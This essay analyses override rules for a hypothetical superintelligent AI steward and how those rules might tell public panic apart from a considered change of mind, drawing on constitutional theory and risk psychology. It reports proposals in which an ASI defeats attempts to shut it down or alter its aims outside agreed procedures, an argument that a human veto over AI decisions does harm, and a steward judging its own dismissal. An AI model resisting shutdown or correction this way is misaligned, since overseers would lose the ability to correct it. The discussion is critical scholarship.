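# Rules for overriding an advanced AI: telling panic from a considered change of mind

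## The AI steward, the override and the argument for binding ourselves

An AI steward is an artificial intelligence, far more capable than people, that holds delegated authority over important public functions. It might keep the peace between states, run a health system or police the development of other AI. The steward is hypothetical, but writers on the future of AI have begun to propose versions of it, and some want humans to keep a way of taking the authority back. A human decision to do so is an override. People could suspend some of the steward's powers, correct its goals, replace it with another system, or dissolve the arrangement and go back to running things themselves.

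An override rule is the procedure that people must complete before an override takes effect. The simplest is a majority vote with immediate effect. Drafters can make it more demanding by adding a waiting period, a two-thirds threshold, a citizens' assembly, a review stage or an expiry date that forces a fresh decision. These additions are meant to stop overrides driven by panic, meaning collective fear that would not survive better information and time to reflect, while allowing a considered change of mind, which people would still endorse after weighing the evidence and the main objections. It is far from obvious that any procedure can do this, because a frightened public and a well-informed one may demand the same thing.

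### Two proposals

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), an online essay by an AI alignment researcher, proposes that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) act as a night-watchman state at the scale of geopolitics. In political theory, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence and theft and preserves the monopoly on force that lets it do so. The essay imagines a race between the United States and China in which machines take over most important decisions within a year or two, and researchers have luckily learned to build AI they can trust. The ASI would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences that could overpower it, but leave ordinary crime to national governments. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would first tell Russia that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead,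 the ASI would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

Two clauses of the proposal concern overrides. Under the first, the night watchman should prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its founders agreed on when they created it. Under the second, there should be a procedure for amending its duties or retiring it, but it should be difficult and require a consensus of the world's major powers. The author is unsure how to word this. The text should not name the United States and China, for instance, because they may not matter much in a hundred years, and naming them could then look as odd as a treaty that still gave great power to the Vatican would look today.

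Under these clauses, the override rule determines which human decisions a superintelligence obeys and which it actively defeats, so the superintelligence would enforce any mistake in the rule's drafting. One reader of the essay commented that a global body with a monopoly on violence comes alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. Another pointed out that the terms of any negotiated exit depend on what happens if the negotiation fails. In today's geopolitics, the alternative to a deal is war, which the night watchman would have abolished.

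Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, argues for a much wider transfer of power in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research group Forethought. The blogger thinks AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Before the handoff, humans should have strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. The systems should also have shown skill at moral philosophy, a willingness to revise their values, stable preferences, enough intelligence for the task and success in smaller jobs, such as running a company.

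According to the essay, once the systems pass, a human veto over their decisions would do harm. Giving a complete amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve his play. When human and AI judgments conflict, the AI will usually be right. The conflicts will mostly be over the reforms people resist most, since people make the more agreeable ones without prompting.

Yet Bentham's Bulldog also wants an early handoff to be reversible, through a legal process "analogous to a constitutional convention" by which humans could retake control. The two positions are compatible if vetoing a move differs from dismissing the player. A chess club, for example, can let its grandmaster choose every move and still send someone else to the next match. But much of the analogy's force comes from facts about chess. Everyone agrees on what winning is, the result is known within hours, and nobody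 doubts that Carlsen is trying to win. An override exists for the case in which that last assumption has failed. A steward would also work on questions where people disagree about what success is.

The essay's better argument against easy overrides is that human control is not necessarily more reversible than AI control. Humans have kept harmful institutions for very long periods. Bentham's Bulldog therefore sees no obvious reason why human power that might later pass to AI should be less risky than AI power that might later pass back to humans.

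### Four outcomes and three positions

Whatever the rule, a dispute over an override ends in one of four ways.

| | Humans override | Humans do not override |
|---|---|---|
| **The steward is sound** | Mistaken override: people lose a good arrangement | The arrangement goes on working |
| **The steward is failing** | Warranted override: people correct the fault | Missed override: the fault continues |

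An override that comes too late also counts as missed for as long as the damage continued. The people making the decision need a rule because they cannot tell which row they are in. The rows describe only the steward, not anyone's state of mind, so a panicking public may remove a steward that really was failing and be right by luck. A filter moves cases from the left column to the right in both rows, which is a gain in the top row and a loss in the bottom row.

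Those who favour free override would let an ordinary majority act at once. They accept some mistaken overrides in exchange for quick correction. They can also argue from equality, since a majority vote gives every citizen's judgment the same weight and favours neither side in advance. But some mistakes are hard to repair. In the night watchman's world, one bad month could be enough to restart the arms race that the founders built the system to end.

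The other extreme is to have no override. Few people defend this for a new and untested steward, and Bentham's Bulldog does not. But the chess analogy leads to this position as confidence in the steward grows, and there is a coherent case for it. If the steward judges better than any human procedure could, each chance to override it is mostly a chance to make a mistake. Everything then depends on the tests people ran before the handoff, because nothing afterwards can make up for a mistake in them.

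Filtered override covers the wide range of rules in between, such as a one-week delay or a required consensus of the major powers. A single hostile government could block that consensus indefinitely, so in practice requiring it may amount to no override.

### The Ulysses argument

The traditional case for filters comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears, tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until they have passed the sirens' island. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, describes the general pattern, in which a person's preferences at the moment of action differ from those they held beforehand. Panicking is one of his examples.

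The philosopher Jon Elster built a theory on the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). As Rothwell (2025) recounts in *Ulysses Rebound*, a dissertation on constitutional commitment, he set five conditions for an act of self-binding:

- The person acts now in order to make a particular later choice more likely.
- If the act changes the later options, it must not leave all the old ones open.
- It sets some process going in the outside world, so a private resolution does not count.
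- It meets less resistance now than the later choice would have met without it.
- It is a deliberate act, and not an omission.

Politicians and theorists had long applied the same idea to whole societies. The American senator John Potter Stockton called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". Friedrich Hayek compared a constitution to Peter Sober binding Peter Drunk. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) traces the comparison back to Spinoza, who cited Persian kings with no power to repeal established laws.

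Applied to a steward, the argument needs four premises:

1. A community can foresee a later state, a collective fright, in which it will judge the steward badly.
2. Its judgment now is better than its judgment will be then.
3. It can bind itself now in a way that will hold then.
4. The binding will not trap it in an error.

If all four are true, the community should adopt a demanding override rule before any trouble starts.

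Hardly anyone disputes that publics and parliaments sometimes panic. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, reports broad agreement among political theorists that even democracies are vulnerable to mass hysteria. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, concedes that legislative majorities can act out of panic, though he regards this as an aberration and not part of what legislatures are for. But the first premise requires more than that. Ulysses knew where the sirens were, what their song would do, and that nothing he shouted while he could hear it would be worth heeding. The drafter of an override rule knows only that alarms will come, some of them baseless and others raised because the steward has begun to fail. A rule that ignored every alarm, as Ulysses' crew was told to ignore his shouting, would ignore the justified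 ones too.

Even where the premise holds, it may justify only a cooling-off period. In Kis's summary, Waldron argues that outbreaks of hysteria are short, so a delaying procedure could deal with them and leave majority rule intact. On that view, the prospect of panic gives no reason for a two-thirds threshold, which still binds after everyone has calmed down.

### Whether the later public judges worse

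Waldron's main objection is to the second premise, on which most of the argument depends. He devoted a 1998 chapter, *Precommitment and Disagreement*, to the subject and returned to it in 2006. Ulysses is one man with a lucid state and a deranged one, whereas a political community consists of many people who disagree in good faith. When a later majority rejects what an earlier one decided, it is usually because opinion has shifted, and nothing makes the earlier majority lucid and the later one deranged. Waldron concludes that binding is defensible as a guard against aberrations, but not against changes of mind on questions where reasonable people differ.

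The objection is stronger for a steward than it was for bills of rights, because the later public will know more than the founders did. Ulysses had nothing to learn from the sirens that should have changed his plan, but citizens twenty years after a steward's founding will have seen how it governs, which its founders could not. The founders may not be calm, either. The night-watchman essay predicts that its treaty will emerge from a period it calls chaotic, unstable and scary, with great powers close to conflict. A binding adopted under those conditions could itself be the product of fear, in which case the people imposing it would be the ones with impaired judgment.

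Elster came to share much of the worry. In *Ulysses Unbound* he withdrew his earlier suggestion that electorates bind themselves, partly because constitutions often bind other people. On Rothwell's account of his reasoning, an individual has a part that plans for the long term and can fairly claim to be in charge, while a society has competing groups, none with an inherent claim to speak for the whole. In Elster's phrase, a society has "neither an ego nor an id". In the eighteenth century, Thomas Jefferson had made the same complaint about binding later generations, writing that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation could make a perpetual constitution.

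The political theorist Stephen Holmes, in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), defends binding without treating the people bound as if they were drunk. He argues that a group cannot decide anything until it has settled how to decide, and that it cannot keep reopening that question. On his view, constitutional rules, like rules of grammar, make it possible to take part. Waldron replies that this is true but beside the point, because settling a procedure in advance differs from ruling out particular results. He seems right about override rules. Holmes gives a good reason to fix some override rule early, so that nobody has to improvise one during a crisis. But a simple majority rule would meet that need as well as a unanimity rule would, so his argument doesn't help a drafter decide how demanding the rule should be.

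Kis does more to rescue the premise. He accepts everything Waldron says about disagreement and drops the comparison between a sober and a disordered state of mind. He argues that what matters is which procedure is more likely to produce correct decisions, and that calm people who disagree about a decision can still agree about that. His example is the choice between elected assemblies and direct popular votes. Representatives have staff, time and a real chance of affecting the result. In a huge electorate, a single vote almost never decides anything, so people have little reason to inform themselves, and their errors may all lean the same way. Condorcet's jury theorem seems to favour the largest possible electorate, because a majority of a very large number of voters is almost certain to be right if each voter is more likely than not to be right. But the theorem takes each voter's accuracy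 as fixed, however large the electorate.

This reply is the most useful one for anyone drafting an override rule, because it replaces a claim about the public's sanity with the testable claim that people who go through the procedure judge the steward more accurately than people who do not. But it supports requiring hearings, expert evidence and time to think just as much for a decision to renew the steward's mandate as for a decision to remove it. Accuracy alone does not explain why keeping the steward should be easier than removing it, which is what Waldron's imaginary dissenting citizen asks.

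The answer depends on whether a mistaken override or a missed one is the graver error. *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (Fallon, 2008) defends the courts against Waldron without claiming that judges understand rights better than legislators do. It proposes giving both a veto over laws that might reasonably be thought to violate rights. The same reasoning would justify giving several bodies a veto over the override if a mistaken override is the graver error. If a missed override is graver, it justifies the opposite design, in which any one of several bodies can stop the steward alone. Homer's story settles the question because only one of the two errors is fatal, but with an AI steward either might be.

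### Whether the binding can hold, and whether it can let go

The third premise is the weak one for ordinary constitutions. A person can give something outside himself control over his choices, but, as Elster came to stress, almost nothing outside a society can hold it to its commitments. A determined enough population can amend or ignore its constitution. James Madison feared that written limits on power would prove mere "parchment barriers".

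Advanced AI could change this completely. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines what artificial general intelligence would make feasible, defining it as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. An institution run by such systems could store a detailed statement of its founders' values with no loss of information. When a new kind of case arose, it could start a freshly reset copy of the original system and ask for a ruling, so that its values would not change with experience. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its purpose for at least millions of years. These are claims about what is possible, not forecasts that anyone will try. But they mean that the founders of an AI steward have to worry that its constraints will hold, which is the opposite of what worried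 constitutional theorists.

Binding can be looser than that. Elster's list of methods includes the smoker who tells his friends that he is giving up. He can still smoke, but his friends will make sarcastic comments if he does. An override rule can work in the same way. It can let a legislature dismiss the steward by a simple majority, but require it to publish its reasons and answer the main objections so that it can't do so casually.

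Someone also has to judge when the conditions for release are met. In Waldron's example, a drinker gives his car keys to a friend. This works only through the friend's judgment at midnight, which the drinker does not control. Ulysses avoided the problem by giving his crew an order that needed no interpretation, but a rule that permits overrides "after due consideration" needs a lot of interpretation. The night-watchman essay suggests that the system might resolve ambiguities in its own instructions, perhaps by simulating a panel of people and adopting the agreement they would reach. If that power extended to the override clause, the system would judge whether the conditions for its own dismissal had been met.

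The fourth premise is the hardest to secure. In a variant of the car-keys story that Rothwell discusses, the drinker's child falls ill during the party, and everyone else is drunk or has no licence. Rothwell answers that the arrangement was still a real commitment, just a bad one in the circumstances. That may be enough for a theory of commitment, but an override rule has to provide a way out in such an emergency. Ulysses knew his danger would end once the ship had passed the island, and the ropes could then come off. A steward's founders must write a release clause for dangers whose timing they can't predict. Elster's version of their dilemma is that a constitution with no exit may become a suicide pact, while one with an easy exit is no use for preventing suicide.

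The solution, if there is one, is a filter that lets warranted overrides through more readily than panicked ones. Its success can be measured by its separating power, which is the chance that a warranted override passes divided by the chance that a panicked one does. A filter that passes 60 per cent of warranted overrides and 20 per cent of panicked ones has a separating power of 3. A rule so strict that it stops 95 per cent of both has a separating power of 1, so it reduces the number of overrides without increasing the share that are warranted. The Ulysses argument assumes that separating power is high without giving a reason to expect it.

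A short online essay, *Humanity needs a Ulysses Pact for AI*, casts AI as the siren song and the people who pursue it as those who need tying up, which shows how easily the image serves either side. It then asks what would have happened if Ulysses had still ordered the ship to turn back after his crew untied him. A rule that releases him after the island has to treat that order as his considered will. Anyone who believes that the song has lasting effects will want to keep him tied for longer, but that reasoning doesn't determine when to release him.

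## Defining panic and change of mind so that a rule can use them

Ulysses' crew knew the danger was over once they had passed the Sirens' island. People applying an override rule have no such landmark, so they need a sign of panic that they can observe from outside and that is absent when citizens have changed their minds for good reasons.

The word "panic" gives little guidance because it has several meanings. *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes five uses: an individual's panic attack, mass hysteria with physical symptoms, the flight of a crowd, moral panic, and the general insecurity of societies that face risks they cannot control. A panicked override would look most like a moral panic, in which part of the population demands that officials protect it from people it believes to be dangerous. Such a demand passes through meetings and ballots,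 can last for months, and need not involve flight.

People usually call a decision panicked for one of five reasons: those who made it acted too fast, were too emotional, picked up the belief from one another instead of from evidence, ignored how likely the danger was, or would not have stood by the decision after informed reflection. The last of these is the working definition of panic.

A good test for telling panic from a change of mind would have to handle some difficult cases. A decision can be quick and correct, as when a family runs from a burning house, and a town may take two years to reach a mistaken conclusion. A country may fear something for decades, which could be a long error or a settled judgment. A population may also come to want something different without learning any new facts, which looks like a change of mind rather than panic.

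### What people do in disasters

Sociologists have studied panic for decades and have seldom found it. Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, reports that most scholars consider panic rare and brief, and think it usually involves only a handful of people. The most famous supposed example is the American radio play that presented a Martian invasion as news. Only 12 per cent of the audience gave the story any credence, and the reports of people fleeing came from newspapers, not from the survey that made the case famous. A Swedish station later broadcast a fictional report of a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were describing widespread panic. A systematic survey found that fewer than one in ten of the audience had believed the programme, fewer than one in a hundred had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

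Panic is also rare in real danger. Quarantelli cites studies of a nightclub fire that killed 160 people and a rock concert stampede that killed 11, and in both, most people cooperated with one another. According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, panic is rare because it usually occurs only when people expect to be trapped in a confined space, the exits seem to be closing, flight looks like the only way to survive and nobody is there to help. The University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance.

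This research is about people escaping immediate danger, so it does not show that an electorate judges distant, technical risks well. But it removes the usual reason for expecting frightened people to behave badly. The Swedish case also gives drafters a reason not to rely on media reports of panic. A rule that slowed overrides whenever the media reported panic would have slowed one that night, when there was hardly any panic.

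The people in charge may be no calmer than the public. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, describe how elites can fear panic in the public, cause it, or panic themselves. Their examples include the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and they offer a way to sort cases without estimating how often each kind happens. Still, a filter that moves the decision from voters to a council of ministers protects against panic only if the ministers are less prone to it.

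### Speed and intensity

Speed is the easiest sign of panic to measure and probably the least informative. If an AI steward running an electricity grid began cutting off hospitals, a parliament that suspended it within the hour would have plenty of evidence. A fast decision suggests panic only when people decide faster than anyone could have assessed the evidence. It takes minutes to notice a blackout, but it might take months to establish that a steward had been slanting its advice for years. A one-day vote could therefore be sensible in the first case and reckless in the second, and drafters have to choose the number of days before they know which case they will face.

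The intensity of people's emotion is no better a test for panic. Aguirre notes that strong emotion does not prevent reasoning, and that it can be highly rational when a fire threatens your life. And a public that has held a mistaken fear for twenty years may feel quite calm about it.

### Beliefs caught from other people

An alarm can also be slow, sincere and wrong. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) attribute such alarms to availability cascades, in which two social processes interact with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt the belief that others seem to hold. In a reputational cascade, people say what they think will win approval, whatever they privately believe. Each person who speaks up makes the danger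 easier to bring to mind, so it seems more likely, and more people speak up. A striking event usually sets off the process, and activists or officials with an agenda may work to keep it going.

Suppose three residents of a town have weak evidence of a danger and sign a petition about it, and ten thousand neighbours with no evidence sign because the three did. The petition still reflects only three people's evidence. Condorcet's jury theorem in its standard form doesn't apply here, because it assumes that voters make their mistakes independently.

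The main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste in a disused canal, and the local government later built houses around it. The canal overflowed in 1976. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, which the federal Environmental Protection Agency did not consider threatening. But the local press and a determined residents' campaign kept attention on the danger, and in August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency. Anyone who questioned the alarming studies that followed risked fierce criticism. In early 1980 the governor appointed an expert panel, which endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this made no appreciable difference. That May some residents took two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of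 700 more families. By the end of the year Congress had passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites.

Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had yet proved that the contamination posed a significant risk to anyone, though this does not show that it was safe. If they were right, the alarm survived two years of argument and an expert review, two filters that a drafter might have relied on. The fear lasted much longer, and in 1987 Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, above water pollution and the thinning of the ozone layer. Kuran and Sunstein warn that mass delusions of this kind "may last indefinitely".

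Imitation is still a poor sign of panic, because many sound beliefs spread the same way. Kuran and Sunstein don't consider it irrational to follow others when you know little yourself, and their list of cascades includes the struggle for black civil rights as well as McCarthyism. Few citizens could check a superintelligent steward's work themselves, so those who trusted it would mostly be relying on experts and neighbours. A test that excluded beliefs people took from others would exclude most of the support for keeping the steward as well as most of the opposition.

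### Ignoring the odds

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) describes how, when a danger stirs strong emotions, people concentrate on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. Correcting their estimate of the probability therefore changes little, though it might help when the availability heuristic has led them to misjudge it.

In the best-known evidence, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked participants what they would pay to get out of an imaginary experiment. The median was $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10. The same increase in risk raised the median payment eighteenfold for the money and by less than half for the shock.

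In his own test, Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average offer by 173 per cent. When he described it in gruesome terms, the increase was 81 per cent. He had predicted a gap in that direction, but it was not statistically significant. There is also some reason for caution about the earlier paper. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a large project in 2018 failed to reproduce a companion experiment about attractive prizes and found a tiny effect in the opposite direction. That failure does not concern the shock experiment, and Sunstein cites several other studies in support. In one, the difference between people's outrage about nuclear waste and their indifference to radon affected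 their reactions almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Even a large effect would be hard to use as a mark of panic about a steward. Sunstein allows that people might do well to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability, and nobody has statistics on how often superintelligent stewards fail. Ignoring the odds is also sometimes correct. If a failing steward would do a thousand times as much damage as a mistaken override, removing it is justified whether the chance of failure is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, and a voter who treats the two alike is reasoning correctly. The mark is no help with a change of values, because the disagreement may not be about risk.

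### What people would think if they knew more

The working definition handles the awkward cases better than the other marks. The family that ran from the fire would still endorse running. If Kuran and Sunstein are right, a better-informed public would not have endorsed the response to Love Canal. The definition does not depend on how long a fear has lasted, so even a fear of twenty years can be panic. However, nobody can observe what people would think under conditions that do not exist.

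In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to make this idea precise enough to build into a machine. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is to take box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should start by working out humanity's volition. It would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together, and it would act where those wishes agreed.

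Under this scheme an override clause is almost redundant, because the AI should already have changed course or shut itself down if people would later reject its rule. Yudkowsky writes, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". An objection that people would withdraw once they understood the situation would count for much less, although their immediate wishes would keep some weight.

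He also names three things that can make a volition hard to use: spread (unpredictability), muddle (self-contradiction) and distance (how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today). The distance is short in the example of Fred's box, since he would agree as soon as someone told him where the diamond was. Yudkowsky thinks a person helping another should go no further than that, and should accept Fred's decision if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. A drafter who accepted the same limit could discount a vote that people cast in ignorance, but not one that they repeated after hearing the case against it.

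Changes of value can come much later. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Some would be glad that slavery had ended, but he expects that even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that. Better information about 2000 is what would horrify them, so more of it might not help. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. The founders of a steward would be claiming such a veto if they bound successors who had come to care more about governing themselves than about being governed well. The founders might have correctly predicted everything those successors know about the steward's performance.

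The question comes up because programmers might want to see where their AI would take humanity before releasing it permanently. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 to let the AI proceed or 0 to stop it. The judge could not adjust the AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, explains this restriction with a story about ancient Greeks. If they had built such an AI and looked at its plans, the lack of glorious deaths in battle might have horrified them into overriding it. If they had refused on principle to look, an error in the design might have turned their world into paperclips. Allowing only one bit reduces the temptation to rewrite the future, but a judge from 1800 could still veto it.

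The online essay *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* criticises a version of the proposal in which the judge is an extrapolated mind. It argues that there are a great many ways to get from an actual person to an idealised one, with no objectively correct method and no correct point at which to stop. Asking which method the idealised person would prefer is circular, because someone has to choose a method to find out.

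The essay shows how an apparent safeguard could make things worse. If designers require the idealised mind to approve of the procedure that produced it, they favour minds that approve of whatever procedure produces them. A man named Steve might detest such minds and still end up with one as his representative. He would not object, because he does not understand the procedure. His representative would be happy, and the AI would be pursuing the goal its designers gave it. The essay accepts that such a judge might be worth having but warns against treating it as complete protection.

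Some methods are still better than others, since any sensible one gives Fred box B. But sensible methods will agree less as the distance grows, and a dispute over what a society should value is likely to involve a large distance. Using the method on overrides would also mean trusting someone to run it on a whole population. The steward might be the only one capable of that, and it would then be judging overrides of itself.

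### What officials can record

The people running an override procedure will have dates, ballots, polls and documents to work from. They can find an observable proxy for each mark of panic, but whichever proxy they use, they will sometimes mistake panic for a considered change of mind, and sometimes the reverse.

| Mark | Possible proxy | Panic it could miss | Sound decision it could block |
|---|---|---|---|
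| Speed | Days from first motion to final vote | An alarm that lasts for years | Suspending a steward that is cutting off hospitals |
| Intensity | Protests and polls of public worry | A mistaken fear that has become routine | A response to an obvious disaster |
| Imitation | Whether separate inquiries agree | Inquiries that all rely on one faulty study | A sound warning that only one group can investigate |
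| Ignoring the odds | Whether answers change with the stated risk | A fear based on the wrong figure | Caution about a very costly failure |
| Failure on reflection | A second vote after hearings | A fear that the hearings feed | A valid objection that voters tire of defending |

Hearings could plausibly make a fear grow. Sunstein reports that discussing an unlikely danger tends to make people more concerned about it, even when most of what they hear is trustworthy reassurance.

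How much these errors matter depends on the filter's separating power, which is the rate at which warranted overrides pass divided by the rate at which panicked ones do. If a panicking public overrides a steward that happens to be failing, the override counts as warranted, because stopping it would leave the failing steward in place.

Suppose a country makes 100 attempts to override its steward over a long period, of which 20 are warranted and 80 are panicked. The rule lets an override take effect only if a majority still supports it after six months. Support lasts that long in 16 of the 20 warranted cases, or 80 per cent. If every panic is of the short-lived kind and only 10 per cent of them last six months, 8 of the 80 get through. The rule's separating power is the 80 per cent of warranted overrides that pass divided by the 10 per cent of panicked ones that do, or 8. Of the 24 overrides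 that take effect, two-thirds are warranted, compared with a fifth of the original attempts. In general, such a rule multiplies the odds that an override is warranted by its separating power, which here raises them from 1 to 4 to 2 to 1.

Now suppose that half of the panics are cascades like the one at Love Canal, and that 80 per cent of those last six months. The filter passes 32 of the 40 cascades and 4 of the 40 short-lived panics, so 45 per cent of all panics get through. Its separating power drops to about 1.8, and fewer than a third of the overrides that take effect are warranted. The rule itself has not changed, and in any single case the officials applying it would see the same thing as before, a majority that had lasted six months.

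## Deciding how much weight fear deserves

A majority that has lasted six months may be frightened and still be right. Whether its fear is a reason to discount what it wants depends on what the steward is doing and on whether frightened people have noticed something that calmer people have missed.

### Fitting, useful and good

Suppose a minister tells the public not to fear the steward. She might mean that the steward is safe, that fear will make matters worse, or that it is ungrateful to fear a system that has served everyone well. Inspecting the steward could settle only whether it is safe. Philosophers call a fear fitting if its object is dangerous in the way the frightened person believes, and a fear can be fitting without being useful or admirable.

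Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson gave this distinction its standard form in 2000, in a paper on what they called the moralistic fallacy. A person commits it by reasoning that if an emotion would be wrong to feel, it must misrepresent its object. In one of their examples, which Yao recounts in *The good fit* (2023), a bereaved spouse ought not to grieve because grieving would harm the children, but the death is still sad. In another, a warrior faces a battle that must not be lost. Fear would not help him fight, so the ideally brave man feels none, though the battle is as dangerous as ever. A minister commits the fallacy if she argues that the steward must be sound because public alarm would crash the markets. A campaigner makes the matching mistake if he treats the benefits of alarm, such as getting inspections funded, as proof of danger.

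Yao agrees that these are mistakes but argues that moral criticism of an emotion is sometimes relevant. She draws on an Aristotelian view that feeling accurately is itself a moral achievement, because people who care about the right things see them more clearly. A vice can then be a sign that someone sees things inaccurately. For example, someone who fears the steward only because he cannot bear to be outranked by a machine is probably a poor judge of its faults. This may well be right about individuals, but a rule that relied on it would require officials to judge voters' characters.

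Knowing that a fear is fitting doesn't help a drafter much either, because even a small chance of serious harm can make some anxiety fitting. In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, Fritz imagines a lottery with 1,000 slips of paper, one of which has your name on it. If that slip is drawn, you lose your most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety seems fitting at those odds, and Fritz thinks it would still be fitting with 100,000 slips. By that standard, some anxiety about a superintelligent steward is always fitting from the day it takes office, so a drafter needs to know how much anxiety is fitting and whether that amount has grown.

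Fritz also distinguishes fear that fits the facts from fear that fits the evidence a person has. If a fault in the logs makes a trustworthy steward look murderous, fear of it fits the evidence but not the facts. Officials deciding on an override can only compare the fear with the evidence.

### Whether fear spoils emergency decisions

The best-known challenge to the idea that fear makes for bad decisions comes from two American law professors, Posner and Vermeule, writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Civil libertarians were arguing that courts should hold governments to the ordinary constitutional rules in an emergency, partly because frightened people support unwise and excessive policies. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) calls this the panic theory and replies that fear is often the correct response to a threat, and that if a panic shatters a constitutional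 structure, the structure may have deserved it. In a 2007 summary of their later book for Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium*, they add that fear can improve decisions by supplying motivation. Vermeule's *Libertarian Panics* notes a further criticism of the standard account, that a panic can be justified even if it arose in a disreputable way.

Posner and Vermeule accept that fear can overwhelm people and officials, but they also found little evidence that constitutions or other laws can control panic. They doubt that panicked people can view their own fear with detachment, overcome it, or choose the laws they would have chosen when calm. If they are right, a filter may delay a frightened public without improving its judgment.

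Stephen Holmes, the defender of constitutional binding, has the strongest reply. His *In Case of Emergency* (2009) describes two nurses preparing a transfusion for his daughter, who was in a coma after a fall. One read the blood type from the bag, and the other read the patient's name and blood type from the file. Then they swapped roles and did it again. He explains in *Rules for Calamity and Crisis*, a newspaper version of the argument in Daily News Egypt, that professionals follow such scripts because people in a crisis make predictable, avoidable errors, largely out of panic.

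The script works as a filter without calming the nurses, because it catches the wrong bag of blood however frightened they are. It also takes less than a minute, so it barely delays the transfusion. But hospitals know from long experience which mistakes nurses make, and anyone can check a label. Nobody has enough experience removing superintelligent stewards to know which mistakes are common. Drafters can copy the script for the parts of an override that can be checked in a similar way, for example by having two separate teams confirm that an alleged fault occurred and that the steward caused it, but such checks can't settle whether to dissolve the steward.

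Cole (2008), in *No Reason to Believe*, objects to a different part of the professors' case, their trust in the executive to weigh liberty against security. He argues that because people rely on the executive for security, they should doubt that it will give liberty enough weight. The same doubt applies to a steward whose job is to keep the peace and which asks for wider powers in an emergency, and an argument for respecting fear can help it get those powers.

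### Jonas and the alarms that prevent disasters

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born philosopher of technology, thought that people could learn from fear. His "heuristics of fear" rests on the idea that we recognise what matters to us when we see that it is at stake (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*). Citizens who have never thought much about elections may discover how much they value them when a steward proposes to postpone one. Their alarm is weak evidence of whether the steward is malfunctioning, but it identifies a loss that the steward's designers may not have accounted for.

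Jonas also defended people whose warnings do not come true. *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes him as writing that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it deeply unjust to mock alarmists because things had turned out well. If engineers raise an alarm, parliament corrects the steward and no disaster follows, the case will look like a false alarm in the records. Judging alarms by whether disaster followed will therefore make them seem less reliable than they are.

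Every false prophet can use the same defence, because a baseless alarm that ends in an override is also followed by no disaster. Only an examination of the steward could distinguish the two cases. Fear also gives no guidance when either choice could lead to catastrophe, as it could if the steward were preventing a war. Jonas's own fear of ecological ruin led him to consider tyranny and noble lies as ways of averting it, and critics called him an authoritarian for it. By the same reasoning, a public that feared war enough could give a steward more power and then be too afraid to take it back. History News Network's *Libertarian Panics* quotes Vermeule's remark that "panicked crowds may run in any direction." A filter that applies only to removing a steward would not stop a panicked public from giving it more power.

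### What an alarm adds to the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a public alarm should change the view of someone with no other information. If 20 of 1,000 stewards are failing, the chance that any given one is failing starts at 2 per cent. Suppose that over some period half of the failing stewards cause an alarm, as do 5 per cent of the sound ones, so an alarm is ten times likelier if the steward is failing. There would then be 10 alarms about failing stewards and 49 about sound ones, so about 17 per cent of the alarms would be right.

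So the alarm has raised the probability that the steward is failing more than eightfold, to 17 per cent, but the alarm is still probably false. People arguing about panic can easily overlook both facts. Whether 17 per cent is enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. The absence of alarm is also evidence, though weaker. Among the 941 stewards that caused no alarm, 10 are failing, or about 1 per cent.

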